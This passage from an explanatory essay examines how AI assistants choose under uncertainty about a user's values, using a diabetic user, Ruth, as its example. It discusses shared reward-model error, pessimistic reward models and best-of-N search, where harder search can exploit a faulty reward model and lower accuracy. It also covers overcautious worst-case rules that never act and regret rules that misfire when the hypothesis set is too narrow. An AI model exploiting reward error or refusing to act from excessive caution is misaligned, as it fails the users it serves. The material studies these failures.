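Disagreement does not reveal an error that all the models share. If every model gives two extra points for a technical style, their scores for the false answer on natural sugars can agree perfectly. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot separate such an error from real quality, because lowering the true quality and raising every model's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. Separating them requires an outside check, such as a blood sugar reading, or a further assumption. The shared error also matters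 more as the search widens. Their upper bound on how much the winning answer's score can overstate its quality, beyond any constant error, doubles when the number of candidates rises from 10 to 10,000.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) adjust a single reward model to give the answers it would select the lowest score, relative to a reference policy's answers, that still fits people's comparisons. When a system used this model to pick the best of several summaries, its choices beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with an ordinary reward model. Xu and colleagues could also train a policy without the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point, and it moved a long way while still performing well. They warn that too much pessimism would rule out good policies.

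Pessimism can also keep a system's results from getting worse as it searches harder. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had language models write many answers to mathematics problems and submit the one with the highest predicted score. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose and then fell, but with their pessimistic selection method it rose and levelled off.

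Still, no selection method can fully make up for a faulty reward model, even one whose average error is low. Suppose the best answer has one chance in 10,000 of appearing, and the reward model's average squared error is 0.0001. Huang and colleagues' theorem then implies that no method can guarantee a regret below 0.25 when rewards run from 0 to 1.

### How far caution can go

All these methods need the set of accounts to be narrow enough. If it contains both the tempted dieter and her exact opposite, any change to Ruth's order is harmful according to at least one account, so a worst-case assistant that starts from her usual order will never change it. The regret rule does act, but with a set this wide it can't guarantee to keep regret below half of the worst possible.

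Canen and Song (2021), in *Counterfactual Analysis Under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, accept that a large identified set can be of little practical use. They propose concentrating on the members whose predictions change least when an uncertain part of the model changes slightly. They acknowledge that the other members fit the data equally well. Nothing suggests that the most stable account of Ruth is the true one. A better reply is that very weak normative assumptions rule out the strangest accounts. For example, hardly anyone would object to assuming that Ruth would rather keep her eyesight than lose it, and that assumption rules out her mirror image.

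Averaging lets the system act, but it requires a prior that the evidence may not support. Christensen and colleagues point out that data never update the part of a prior that concerns what the data cannot identify, so the decision depends on that part however much data arrives. Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the developer counts the accounts. If the developer splits the enjoyment account into three nearly identical versions and gives all four accounts equal weight, the health account's probability drops from a half to a quarter, and the averaging rule switches from A to B. The worst-case and regret rules would still make the same choices.

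A defender of averaging can answer that the assistant seldom needs an exact prior. A is the best of the three actions whenever the health account's probability is above one third, so people who put that probability at 40% and at 90% can agree on A. If reasonable priors fall on both sides of the threshold, the calculation at least shows which disagreement affects the choice.

Averaging and regret also both assume that a point means the same on every account. If the enjoyment account's values were ten times as large, they would describe the same preferences among the three actions, but both rules would switch to B. Ruth's behaviour doesn't show how to compare points across accounts, so someone has to decide, as when comparing welfare between people.

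A set of accounts can also be too narrow. Suppose Ruth once had an eating disorder, and any restriction on her food would set her back, so A and C are worth −20 and B is still worth 3. Neither of the assistant's accounts includes this. The regret rule would choose C, which is 23 points worse than B, but it would have chosen B if the missing account had been added. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on their method, also starts from a prior.

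Developers can test how much a decision depends on an assumption by relaxing it in stages. Christensen and Connault (2019) do this for economic forecasts in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*. They compute the lowest and highest predictions as the truth moves further from an assumption that nobody can test. In Ruth's case, the regret rule selects C as long as C is worth more than 0 on the enjoyment account. The assistant's estimate is 1, so an error of one point could change the decision. This test works for assumptions that someone has written down, so it would not have uncovered the eating disorder, which the assistant could learn about only from Ruth or someone who knows her.

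Finally, a cautious system needs a default for when it is unsure, and no default is neutral. Ruth chose her usual order before she had diabetes, so her choice doesn't show that the order is safe now. Sending nothing would leave her without food. Xu and colleagues measure their scores against a reference policy, so they assume that its answers are a sensible standard.

The assistant could prefer defaults that are easy to undo. That counts in favour of C, although someone who hates being managed may resent even one tap. Another option is to ask Ruth, on a calm morning, what the assistant should do whenever it can't tell what she wants. She could change her answer later, but treating it as authoritative would still be a normative assumption.
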